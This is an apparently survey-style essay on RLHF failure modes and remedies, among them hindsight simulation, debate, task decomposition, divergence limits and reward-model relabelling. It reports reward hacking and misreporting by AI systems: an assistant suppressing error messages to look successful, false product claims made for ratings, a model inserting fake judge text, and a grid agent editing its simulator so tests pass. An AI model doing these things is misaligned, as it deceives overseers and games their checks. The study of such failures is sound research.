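All three gaps require a correct value that the scores can differ from. Factual questions usually have one. But when someone writes to a chatbot after a quarrel with a friend, one rater may think comfort is the most helpful response, and another may think honest criticism is. Giving the reward model each rater's identity would help it predict both opinions, but it wouldn't show which one the chatbot should follow.

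*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found several sensible reasons why raters disagree in two preference datasets. Raters wanted different amounts of technical depth, had different tastes in creative writing, and disagreed about when a system should refuse a request. The right technical depth depends on the user's expertise, which a system can ask about. Disagreement about refusals may persist even when everyone knows everything about the user.

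*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that some ratings don't express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. Others form an opinion on the spot, influenced by the wording or the order of the options. Raters can also understand "helpful" differently, with one looking for information, another for emotional support and a third for something they can act on.

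When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters who were least consistent with themselves from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Noise may not explain all of this change, because removing raters can also flip close votes by chance or remove one side of a real disagreement. Still, the change shows that the apparent target can depend heavily on whose ratings a developer keeps.

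Repeating a comparison under different conditions helps to distinguish hidden context from an unsettled target.

| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Raters split according to something about them, such as income, that the reward model never received | Hidden context |
| Raters disagree until the instructions define "helpful" | They were answering different questions |
| The same person gives different answers when nothing relevant has changed | No settled preference, or careless rating |
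| Each person is consistent, and people still disagree after sharing the facts and a definition | No shared target |

Consistent ratings alone can be misleading, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will give the same answer every time. A developer has to ask raters what they took the word to mean, or revise the instructions and see whether the ratings change.

In the last case, the judgement gap is undefined until someone chooses a standard. OpenAI has partly done this with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. With a standard like that, a developer can say that users' ratings of a flattering reply are too high by a certain amount. A user who wanted comfort could still reasonably disagree, and no further measurement would prove them wrong.

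## Remedies when the evaluator lacks the facts

Evaluators who lack a fact need that fact or a good substitute for it. More ratings from equally uninformed evaluators don't provide either. In the product-feature example, a million extra ratings from customers who can't check the feature would only confirm that they rate claims above hedges. The way to supply the fact or a substitute depends on why the fact is missing.

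### Facts that arrive later

When the outcome comes after the rating, developers could wait for it, but that may take months and means letting real people act on bad advice to produce training data. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the outcome, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A user talks to the assistant and decides what to do. A *world model*, a language model in their experiments, then simulates what happens next, such as whether a television the user bought has 8K resolution. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the conversation, and the rest of the training works as in ordinary RLHF.

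The simulated outcome must not depend on what the assistant told the user. Liang and colleagues explain why by comparing two averages of the user's utility:

foresight value = average utility over the states of the world that the user believes in after the conversation

hindsight value = average utility over the states of the world that the world model considers likely

An assistant can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but it can't raise the hindsight value that way, provided that the world model is never given the conversation. The conversation may persuade a customer to buy option B, but it shouldn't affect what option B is like. If the world model were given the assistant's false claim about 8K resolution, it might describe a delighted customer watching 8K films, and the claim would earn a reward again.

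World models make mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort these models, because their mistakes don't depend on what it says. They extend the argument to simulations by the assistant's own model. This seems right about the assistant's words, but they overlook its influence on what people buy. Suppose the simulator predicts that one brand of television lasts ten years when it lasts three. Recommending that brand will earn good ratings, and training will reinforce the recommendation. The simulator is then a proxy like any other, and strong optimization will favour the purchases it overrates. The risk was small in the shopping experiments, where the outcome depended largely on a product record, but it would be greater for career advice.

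The evaluator also needs to see enough of the outcome. Most of Liang and colleagues' results come from partial hindsight, in which buyers learn only whether the product met their requirement. In a version that revealed everything, satisfaction and utility rose together. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a simulator may not capture a long chain of causes and effects.

### Facts that the set-up hides

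If the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' CUDA example could see every command and error message, suppressing errors would gain the assistant nothing, and stopping early would no longer look like a cover-up. Both failures would disappear, and the developers wouldn't have to know anything about the evaluator's beliefs.

The record has to come from something the assistant doesn't control, because training can make the assistant's own summary more attractive, as it can any other output. Lang and colleagues leave out of their model the case where an AI system reports the results of its own actions, such as one that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. A bank statement would show whether the savings were actually growing.

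How the interface presents the evidence matters too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. People relied on it too heavily when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and evidence. For the television customer, this suggests showing the product record instead of a note that the claim is false. The result may not carry over to reading an agent's log, which is a different task from checking facts.

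Showing evaluators the full record also takes more of their time. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few evaluations of the full record with many quicker ones of a partial view. If the full record is very long, even evaluators who see all of it will need help finding the decisive error.

### Facts that take too long to check

Another AI system can do some of the searching by writing a critique that points out possible errors. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where the evaluator hears only from the system under evaluation.

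Two recent studies tested both with human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies, the participants judged factual claims before and after questioning GPT-4o advisers that could cite reference sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

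| Human judges' accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known topics, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known topics, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate helped judges, while one-sided advice did not. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a mistaken consultant contradicted them. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues found that judges agree more with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result. Ordinary evaluation may therefore get worse as the systems being evaluated improve.

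The second study's gain looks larger than it should because its debate group started ten points below the consultancy group. The final accuracies were only nine points apart, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, which would still leave about a third of the labels wrong.

Developers often use AI judges, and the results with these judges are less consistent. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

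In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. In their experiments, a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong model and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

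In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 points. In training, a false approval does more harm than a false rejection because it rewards bad work. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers can easily check both conditions before relying on a critic.

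A critique may also be hard to judge. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes asking for critiques of critiques, on the grounds that people find it easier to compare two judgements than to grade a long answer from scratch. Elasky and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that this helps, since a single critique provided almost all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. But their judges were AI models, and people may respond differently.

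### Training against a critic

Those experiments tested judges on answers that nobody had optimized to win the judges' approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human evaluators. Their model came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes, r, was the model's reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic with reward 1 − r. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

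Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert text made to look like it came from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near that peak. Training directly on the answer key raised accuracy to 77.3%.

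Accuracy peaks only modestly higher, but staying at the peak matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop. The judge in this experiment could read the whole solution but still couldn't reliably check it, so it resembles a hurried evaluator more than one who never saw the product record.

### Splitting the task

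Task decomposition breaks one hard judgement into easier ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini divide each question into subtasks and answer them. People answered the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined all the answers. The researchers tried this on 191 questions where the model's confidence was lowest.

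People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages, the kind of task that Wen and colleagues' hurried readers did badly on. It rose by 18 points on very difficult expert questions and by 10 on factual questions that required a web search. These gains are uncertain because each comes from no more than about 30 questions. On three tests of detecting deception, accuracy didn't change. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks asked what a conversation was about, when the raters needed to know whether the AI was being deceptive.

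A larger follow-up found a more serious problem, which is that assistance did little to improve accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three were right 62.5% of the time unaided, 61.7% when given up to three suggested answers, and 64.5% when they worked through subtasks.

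On the questions that the assisting model got wrong when it worked alone, however, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with suggestions and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On one set of tasks, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues didn't design the comparison to establish cause and effect, but the drop is large. It also affects the questions that matter most for oversight, because an evaluator who is right only when the model is right adds nothing. This kind of assistance can replace a person's independent errors with errors shared with the model, and a panel of evaluators assisted in the same way wouldn't reveal them.

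### Facts that stay hidden

If nobody can supply the fact, developers can try to correct for what the evaluator believes about it. Lang and colleagues' correction starts from the apparent values that ordinary RLHF learns and looks for underlying values that would produce them, given the evaluator's beliefs. It then trains the assistant on those underlying values rather than on how good the log looks.

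In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means a quiet success and a 90% chance that the assistant installed nothing. The evaluator's choices imply that a silent log is worth 0.5, and other logs show that installing nothing is worth 0. A learner given the 10% figure can calculate that a quiet success is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so it selects normal logging, the best option. Ordinary RLHF uses the 0.5 without this correction and selects verbose logging.

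If the learner wrongly assumes that the evaluator's figure is 20%, it infers that a quiet success is worth only 2.5. Normal logging then appears to be worth 0.75 on average, compared with 1.5 for verbose logging, so the learner makes the same mistake as ordinary RLHF. Any assumed figure above 12.5% has this effect. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values. But here the true figure is 10%, so overestimating it by three percentage points is enough to cause this mistake.

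The researchers tested the correction on four versions of the CUDA and NumPy examples. It found the best action in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices were also compatible with values that would have led to a different action. In the fourth case, the assistant kept suppressing errors. The evaluator was synthetic, so the researchers knew its beliefs exactly.

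Nobody has that knowledge about real evaluators. Their beliefs differ from person to person, and their choices alone don't reveal them. If an evaluator values a silent log at 0.5, they could equally hold a belief of 10% and a value of 5 or a belief of 20% and a value of 2.5. Lang and colleagues point out that people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complicated system. They suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the few features that matter to them, which seems more practical, though someone would still have to measure those expectations.

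### Getting the model to report what it knows

The CUDA assistant receives the error message that the evaluator never sees. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting a model to report such information truthfully, even when nobody can check the report. Paul Christiano and colleagues set out the problem in 2021. If it were solved, an evaluator could ask whether the installation had failed and rely on the answer. Developers might then not need a model of the evaluator's beliefs.

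Training the model to report what it knows is difficult because developers can reward true answers only to questions they can check. On those questions, a model that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that reports what the evaluator would conclude. Their answers differ when a failure is hidden, but developers have no labels for those cases. Lang and colleagues also mention the difficulty of translating the model's internal description of the world into terms that people use. This is a version of Wentworth's pointers problem.

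Lang and colleagues called the problem unsolved in 2024. A central part of it was still open two years later, according to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Developers can train a model on tasks that are easy to check and hope that its good performance carries over to tasks that aren't. But they can't directly measure whether it does, because they would have to evaluate the tasks they can't check.

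Where labels exist, they can be used to train an accurate critic. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded it for matching the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. Even when a model reports what it knows, the judge may not believe it.

### Can training exploit the added information?

The main objection to these remedies is that anything added to the evaluator's view becomes something else to optimize. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's comments grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. A 150-word limit stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic's comments included made-up quotations and false claims that the solver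 had misread the problem. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because attacking them brought a higher reward. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players.

The objection has less force when the system doesn't write the evidence. An input that exposes a bug does so however persuasive the program's author is, and a product record stays the same whatever the assistant says. The objection applies more to critiques, summaries and simulated outcomes, which the system may produce itself.

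A source of information can help the evaluator even if it can be exploited. With both a critique and a rebuttal, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge with a critique alone, even though the critic bluffed. How useful such a source is depends largely on how fast training reduces the judge's accuracy. To measure that, developers need some cases that they check thoroughly and keep out of training.

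Bowkis and colleagues raise a harder version of the objection. They consider AI agents that research whether the next AI system is safe. This task has no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. The findings may also be *correlated*, meaning they tend to be wrong together because they share data, methods or assumptions.

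Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and its being false would make all ten wrong, that chance is at least 10%.

Debate and decomposition don't solve this. Both break a large question into smaller ones, and existing versions assume that the answers are easy to combine. A judge could assess each of the ten studies correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that AI feedback in general becomes more open to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

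Bowkis and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and they don't conclude that decomposition is useless. It helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of AI safety research.

### Does training on approval hide problems?

Wentworth argues that RLHF is an especially bad strategy for making advanced AI safe. Engineers normally make technology safe by building it, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. If that process works for AI, companies will fix the visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them. Safety researchers should therefore concentrate on cases where the process fails, and it can fail when problems are hidden. RLHF hides them, because training on human approval removes the behaviour people object to and leaves the bad behaviour they don't notice.

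Critics reply that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so its value is a matter of degree. If AI safety turns out to be moderately difficult, research on better feedback, including debate, could determine whether it succeeds. Wentworth considers such intermediate cases too rare to matter. That is a judgement about how hard the whole problem is, which none of the experiments above can settle.

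Another reply is that researchers can often make a hidden problem visible enough to work on. Wentworth largely agrees, and values research on the internal workings of AI models for this reason. But he doubts that people can solve the problem by asking an AI system what to worry about, because they would still have to verify its answer.

The argument applies most directly to evaluators who lack facts. The assistant that suppresses error messages produces cleaner logs as training goes on, so developers who read only those logs would think it was steadily improving. If training used a complete record that the assistant couldn't edit, each suppressed error would count against it. Debate is a less certain protection, because to confirm that their critic was helping, Kenton and colleagues had to consult an answer key that the judge never saw.

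## Remedies when the learned reward is overoptimized

When evaluators would reject the outputs that a reward model scores highly, giving the evaluators more facts won't help much. The developer can optimize the score less, fit the reward model better to the evaluators' judgments, or discount the score where it looks unreliable.

Two earlier examples help compare these remedies. The rare-phrase example has a model gap, because 1 answer in 1,000 scores 10 although its quality is −5. The product-feature example has an information gap, because the evaluator can't tell false claims from true ones.

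### Optimizing less

Early stopping means ending training before quality falls. It takes little computing power, but someone has to notice when quality peaks. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested it on two writing tasks, short stories and plans for AI alignment experiments. A strong language model played the expert, and a weaker one supplied the reward. Every 50 to 100 training steps, they had the expert rate new outputs, and they stopped when the ratings fell. This achieved 8% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores for stories, and 39% for plans. The peak came at different times in different runs, and overoptimization was hard to reverse.

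A KL penalty limits how far the system can move from where it started throughout training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge" because it does not correct the faulty score. Some recent large training runs for reasoning omit the penalty, which makes sense when a rule can check the answers, because there is less reason to stay close to the starting system.

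The rare-phrase example shows how large the downside of a KL penalty can be. At the exact optimum, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Penalty weight β | Answers with the phrase | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.16 |
| 3.3 | 1.9% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.14 |
| 1 | 93% | −4.6 |

No KL penalty weight gets average quality much above 0.20, while best-of-50 reaches 1.9. Best-of-50 can't make any answer more than 50 times as likely as before. The KL penalty sets no such cap, and at β = 1 answers with the phrase become about 930 times as likely. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so quality might be higher than these optimum figures if the model never produces the phrase during training.

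Limiting KL divergence also slows the growth of an information gap, but often not by enough. When the product feature is absent, the starting system already makes a false claim one time in six, so always making one requires a KL divergence of only log 6, or 1.8. Always using the rare phrase requires log 1,000, or 6.9. A limit that prevents the system from always using the phrase can therefore still allow many false claims.

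### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty is enough to prevent overoptimization. They treat the score as true quality plus an error. The error is *light-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls at least exponentially fast, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal system's quality grow without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality is unbounded. But if errors make the score heavy-tailed, some systems have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the starting system arbitrarily close to zero. If quality is light-tailed, these systems are hardly better than the starting one.

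Suppose errors follow a standard normal distribution. Raising the average error by 10 then takes a KL divergence of at least 10²/2 = 50. Even choosing the best of 60,000 candidates produces a divergence of only 10. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. These errors have a slightly smaller standard deviation (0.87), but a system can raise their average by 10 with very little KL divergence by occasionally giving an answer with an enormous error.

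| Size of the rare errors | Share of answers that need them | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 6.7% | 0.68 | 8.4 |
| Above 10,000 | 0.067% | 0.013 | 13.0 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.00067% | 0.0002 | 17.6 |

The last column shows a possible repair, which is to limit Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio before taking the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios have a large effect. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. In the paper's experiments, it also kept the learned score closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.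 But the experiments used artificially created heavy tails or direct attacks on the reward model, so they don't show that ordinary training needs this protection. The stricter limit also holds back rare answers that are good.

Real reward models seem to have light-tailed scores, though the evidence is thin. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On text from a chatbot, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But they couldn't search every possible string, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors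 are light-tailed too.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough if the errors depend on quality, as they do in the rare-phrase example. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues also describe a score that is right on average at every level of quality and noisy only for mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. They say that selecting for ever higher scores then returns average quality to 0. The limit should be 1, because the better mediocre answers need a smaller error to get a high score. Their point still holds, because quality stops improving however hard one selects.

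An earlier post on the same theory, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, adds that selecting for high scores can do worse than random choice only if errors depend on quality, but that this can happen even when the evaluator is unbiased.

Capping the score would remove heavy tails, but it can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss. That reward penalizes a ruinous loss no more than a large loss that already reaches the cap.

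### How many candidates to search

The simplest way to limit best-of-N is to use a smaller N. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N is suboptimal in average true reward even with the best choice of N, and proposed a more complicated method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached the opposite conclusion by instead measuring the *win rate*, the chance that the selected answer is better than an ordinary answer from the starting system.

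They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N has nearly the best win rate any method can guarantee. Their bound on the loss from reward hacking grows roughly as N times ε, where ε is how often the reward model ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. In the rare-phrase example, ε is 0.2%, and the win rate peaks at about 94% with 31 candidates and falls to 37% with 1,000.

Whether win rate or average quality is the better measure depends on how bad the worst answers are. Win rate is reasonable for short stories but dangerous for medical advice, because a disastrous answer counts as a loss just as a slightly worse one does. Suppose an answer with the phrase had a quality of −500. With 31 candidates, the win rate would still be 94%, but average quality would be about −13.

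Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as N grows. It chooses at random from the top 1/M of candidates instead of taking the top-ranked one. With M = 50, the rare-phrase system keeps an average quality of about 2.1 even with 10,000 candidates, where ordinary best-of-N falls to −5. But someone still has to choose M, and with M = 1,000, most selected answers would contain the phrase.

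This variant helps little when the objective is missing information. When the product feature is absent, one candidate in six is a false claim, so the top 2% would consist entirely of false claims.

### Fresh labels on the system's own outputs

More comparisons and larger reward models both improve the fit, but under Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, each tenfold increase in comparisons yields only a small gain. Choosing better comparisons can help more. In the rare-phrase example, about 0.2% of comparisons between ordinary answers include the phrase. After best-of-1,000 selection, nearly half of new comparisons would pair an answer that has the phrase with one that doesn't, so a few dozen labels could reveal the problem.

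In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the current system answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized against it. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round.

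Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked much better than the alternatives, though it takes more compute with each round. Restarting each round from the original system was the safest choice but limited how far optimization could go. Systems that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The optimized system had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger systems.

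Detailed feedback can make each label more useful. Ye and Benton had an expert critique each output before scoring it, then trained a reward model to produce similar critiques and scores. They repeated this on new outputs every few hundred steps. For stories by Qwen3-8B, this method achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For plans by Claude Haiku 4.5, it achieved all of the improvement with 10 times fewer.

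The critiques mattered a great deal. A reward model trained on as much data as the most expensive version, but only on the expert's numerical scores, was overoptimized within 200 steps in every round. Putting the expert's guidance in the reward model's prompt, without retraining the model, never achieved more than about 35% of the possible improvement.

Ye and Benton also restarted training from the original system with reward models from different rounds. Training with the second- and third-round models produced the full improvement, but training with the first-round model, which had seen only the original system's outputs, did not. Testing the reward models on ordinary outputs would have missed this difference, because near the starting point they agreed with the expert about equally well.

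It would be convenient to predict overoptimization without checking for it. Ye and Benton tried this with the approximation

predicted change in expert reward ∝ average of (expert reward × proxy advantage)

The proxy advantage is how far the reward model scores an answer above the average answer to the same prompt. Training makes answers more common in proportion to this advantage, so expert reward should rise if the expert also likes those answers. Estimates based on this reasoning almost always predicted improvement, even while measured expert reward was falling. At one sharp drop, a version based on the training gradients predicted a decline, but a much smaller one than occurred. Ye and Benton suspect the cause is sudden failures such as incoherence, invented details and excessive length. Whatever the cause, developers should keep measuring the expert's ratings directly.

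These experiments used a language model as the expert, covered two tasks and ran each method only once or twice. The expert could also judge the work well, unlike evaluators with an information gap. In the product-feature example, customers would give each new false claim the same 0.6 as before.

### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Developers can train a system to find errors in a learned reward before optimization exploits them. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) sets up this search as a game between two language models. One writes an answer, and the other writes an alternative meant to make five preference models disagree about which answer is better. The first model learns to write answers that leave little room for disagreement. People could then label the comparisons on which the preference models disagree most.

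Disagreement among the five models is a moderately good sign of error. Their average verdict was wrong on 24.3% of all test comparisons, but on 40.6% of the 10% where they disagreed most. Before training, 4.4% of the comparisons that the two language models generated both exceeded a high-disagreement threshold and exposed an error. After training, 9.6% did.

That improvement is per comparison generated, but labelling is usually the main expense. The trained pair's high-disagreement comparisons exposed an error 29.7% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the untrained pair's comparisons without any filtering. Labelling a random sample of the untrained pair's comparisons would therefore have found slightly more errors for the same money. The trained search may still be worthwhile if it finds errors that are more serious or that optimization is more likely to exploit. Formenti and colleagues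 haven't yet tested whether retraining on the errors makes a preference model more robust.

The search also misses errors that all five models share, such as a preference for false claims learned from customers who couldn't check the product feature.

### Caution under uncertainty

Developers can also lower the reward during optimization wherever reward models disagree, since disagreement suggests that the score is uncertain. Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 9, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3, but a pessimistic rule that uses the lowest score chooses the second.

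*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes training a reward model to predict a range of possible rewards, then deriving a cautious score from that range. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO.

Measured gains from ensembles are modest, less than three percentage points in Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematics problems. Formenti and colleagues' figures suggest why caution has limited benefits. Discarding the 10% of verdicts with the most disagreement would remove only about a sixth of the errors, and nearly 60% of the discarded verdicts would be correct.

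Wolf and colleagues tried combining reward models from earlier rounds by taking their average or lowest score. Pooling the preference data worked better and needed only one reward model to score each answer, while an ensemble has to run several, which takes more compute at every training step. Like the adversarial search, ensembles also don't fill an information gap that all their members share.

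### Does a fixed objective eventually become catastrophic?

All these repairs leave some error in the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that when an objective rewards only outcomes, a sufficiently capable system will turn almost any such error into a disaster. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a risk of a major blackout that an incompetent agent couldn't have created.

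Their main theorem gives the minimum information about people's true preferences that the objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) · [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

Here v is the lowest acceptable value. ε is the value of perfectly optimizing an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation, and should be close to zero. a is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. If a is small, meaning every outcome is unlikely to be achievable, the objective has to rank a great many outcomes correctly.

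Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but other plausible values give a far smaller figure. With v = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, the formula gives 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which would be expensive but possible to collect. A language model's training text also contains a great deal of information about what people value. Nobody has measured ε or a for a real system, so the theorem doesn't establish that the requirement is out of reach.

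The theorem's least realistic assumption seems to be that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, you could learn that one blackout is bad and still know nothing about whether a blackout a minute later is bad. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same value. They argue that the requirement needn't shrink, but they assume that either all the outcomes in a group are possible or none are. A broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody changes the safety limits" will nearly always contain at least one possible outcome. If a is 0.5 for such a group, the bound falls to about 5 bits.

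The theorem assumes that people's preferences are unrelated to what is possible in the world, although people have built much of it to suit themselves. It also assumes that the developer fixes the objective in advance and the agent optimizes it perfectly. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual feedback, which resembles relabelling, as one remedy. They leave open whether their argument applies to systems that developers train with early stopping and then deploy without further learning.

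A second theorem, Goldilocks' Law, supports limiting capability. Some combination of objective and KL limit does better than an agent that knows nothing about the world or people's preferences, however little information the developer can convey. This holds only if some of the best uninformed strategies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give the size of the benefit or a way to find the right limit. It also assumes a finite number of strategies and outcomes, which excludes the heavy tails that can make a KL limit ineffective.

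The amount of information in the objective matters here, regardless of why some is missing. The objective contains less information if the evaluators never saw certain facts or if the reward model failed to learn certain preferences.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a company treats the product-feature failure as overoptimization and pays for a better reward model. A reward model that scored answers at random would leave the average value at 0.40, while one that reproduced customers' ratings perfectly would lower it to −0.16 with 16 candidates. A better fit makes the system worse because the reward model reproduces the customers' mistake more accurately. Agreement with held-out ratings, the usual measure of success, would still improve steadily.

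The company would also waste money if it had the rare-phrase problem but decided that its evaluators needed more facts. Those evaluators would have rejected the phrase if anyone had shown it to them. Suppose the company pays customers who have used the products to make 500 comparisons between ordinary answers. Only about one comparison would include the phrase, so the new reward model would probably still overrate it. Informed labels also cost more, so the company may end up with fewer labels and a worse fit than before.

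Reducing optimization pressure limits the damage in both cases. Returning to a single candidate restores the product assistant's value to 0.40, but an assistant that claimed the feature only when it was present would reach 0.52. Stopping at 50 candidates gives the rare-phrase system a quality of 1.9, but correcting its reward model would let it reach about 3.9 with 10,000 candidates. Reducing pressure therefore makes sense as a temporary measure while the developer finds out whether the fault lies with the evaluators or the reward model.
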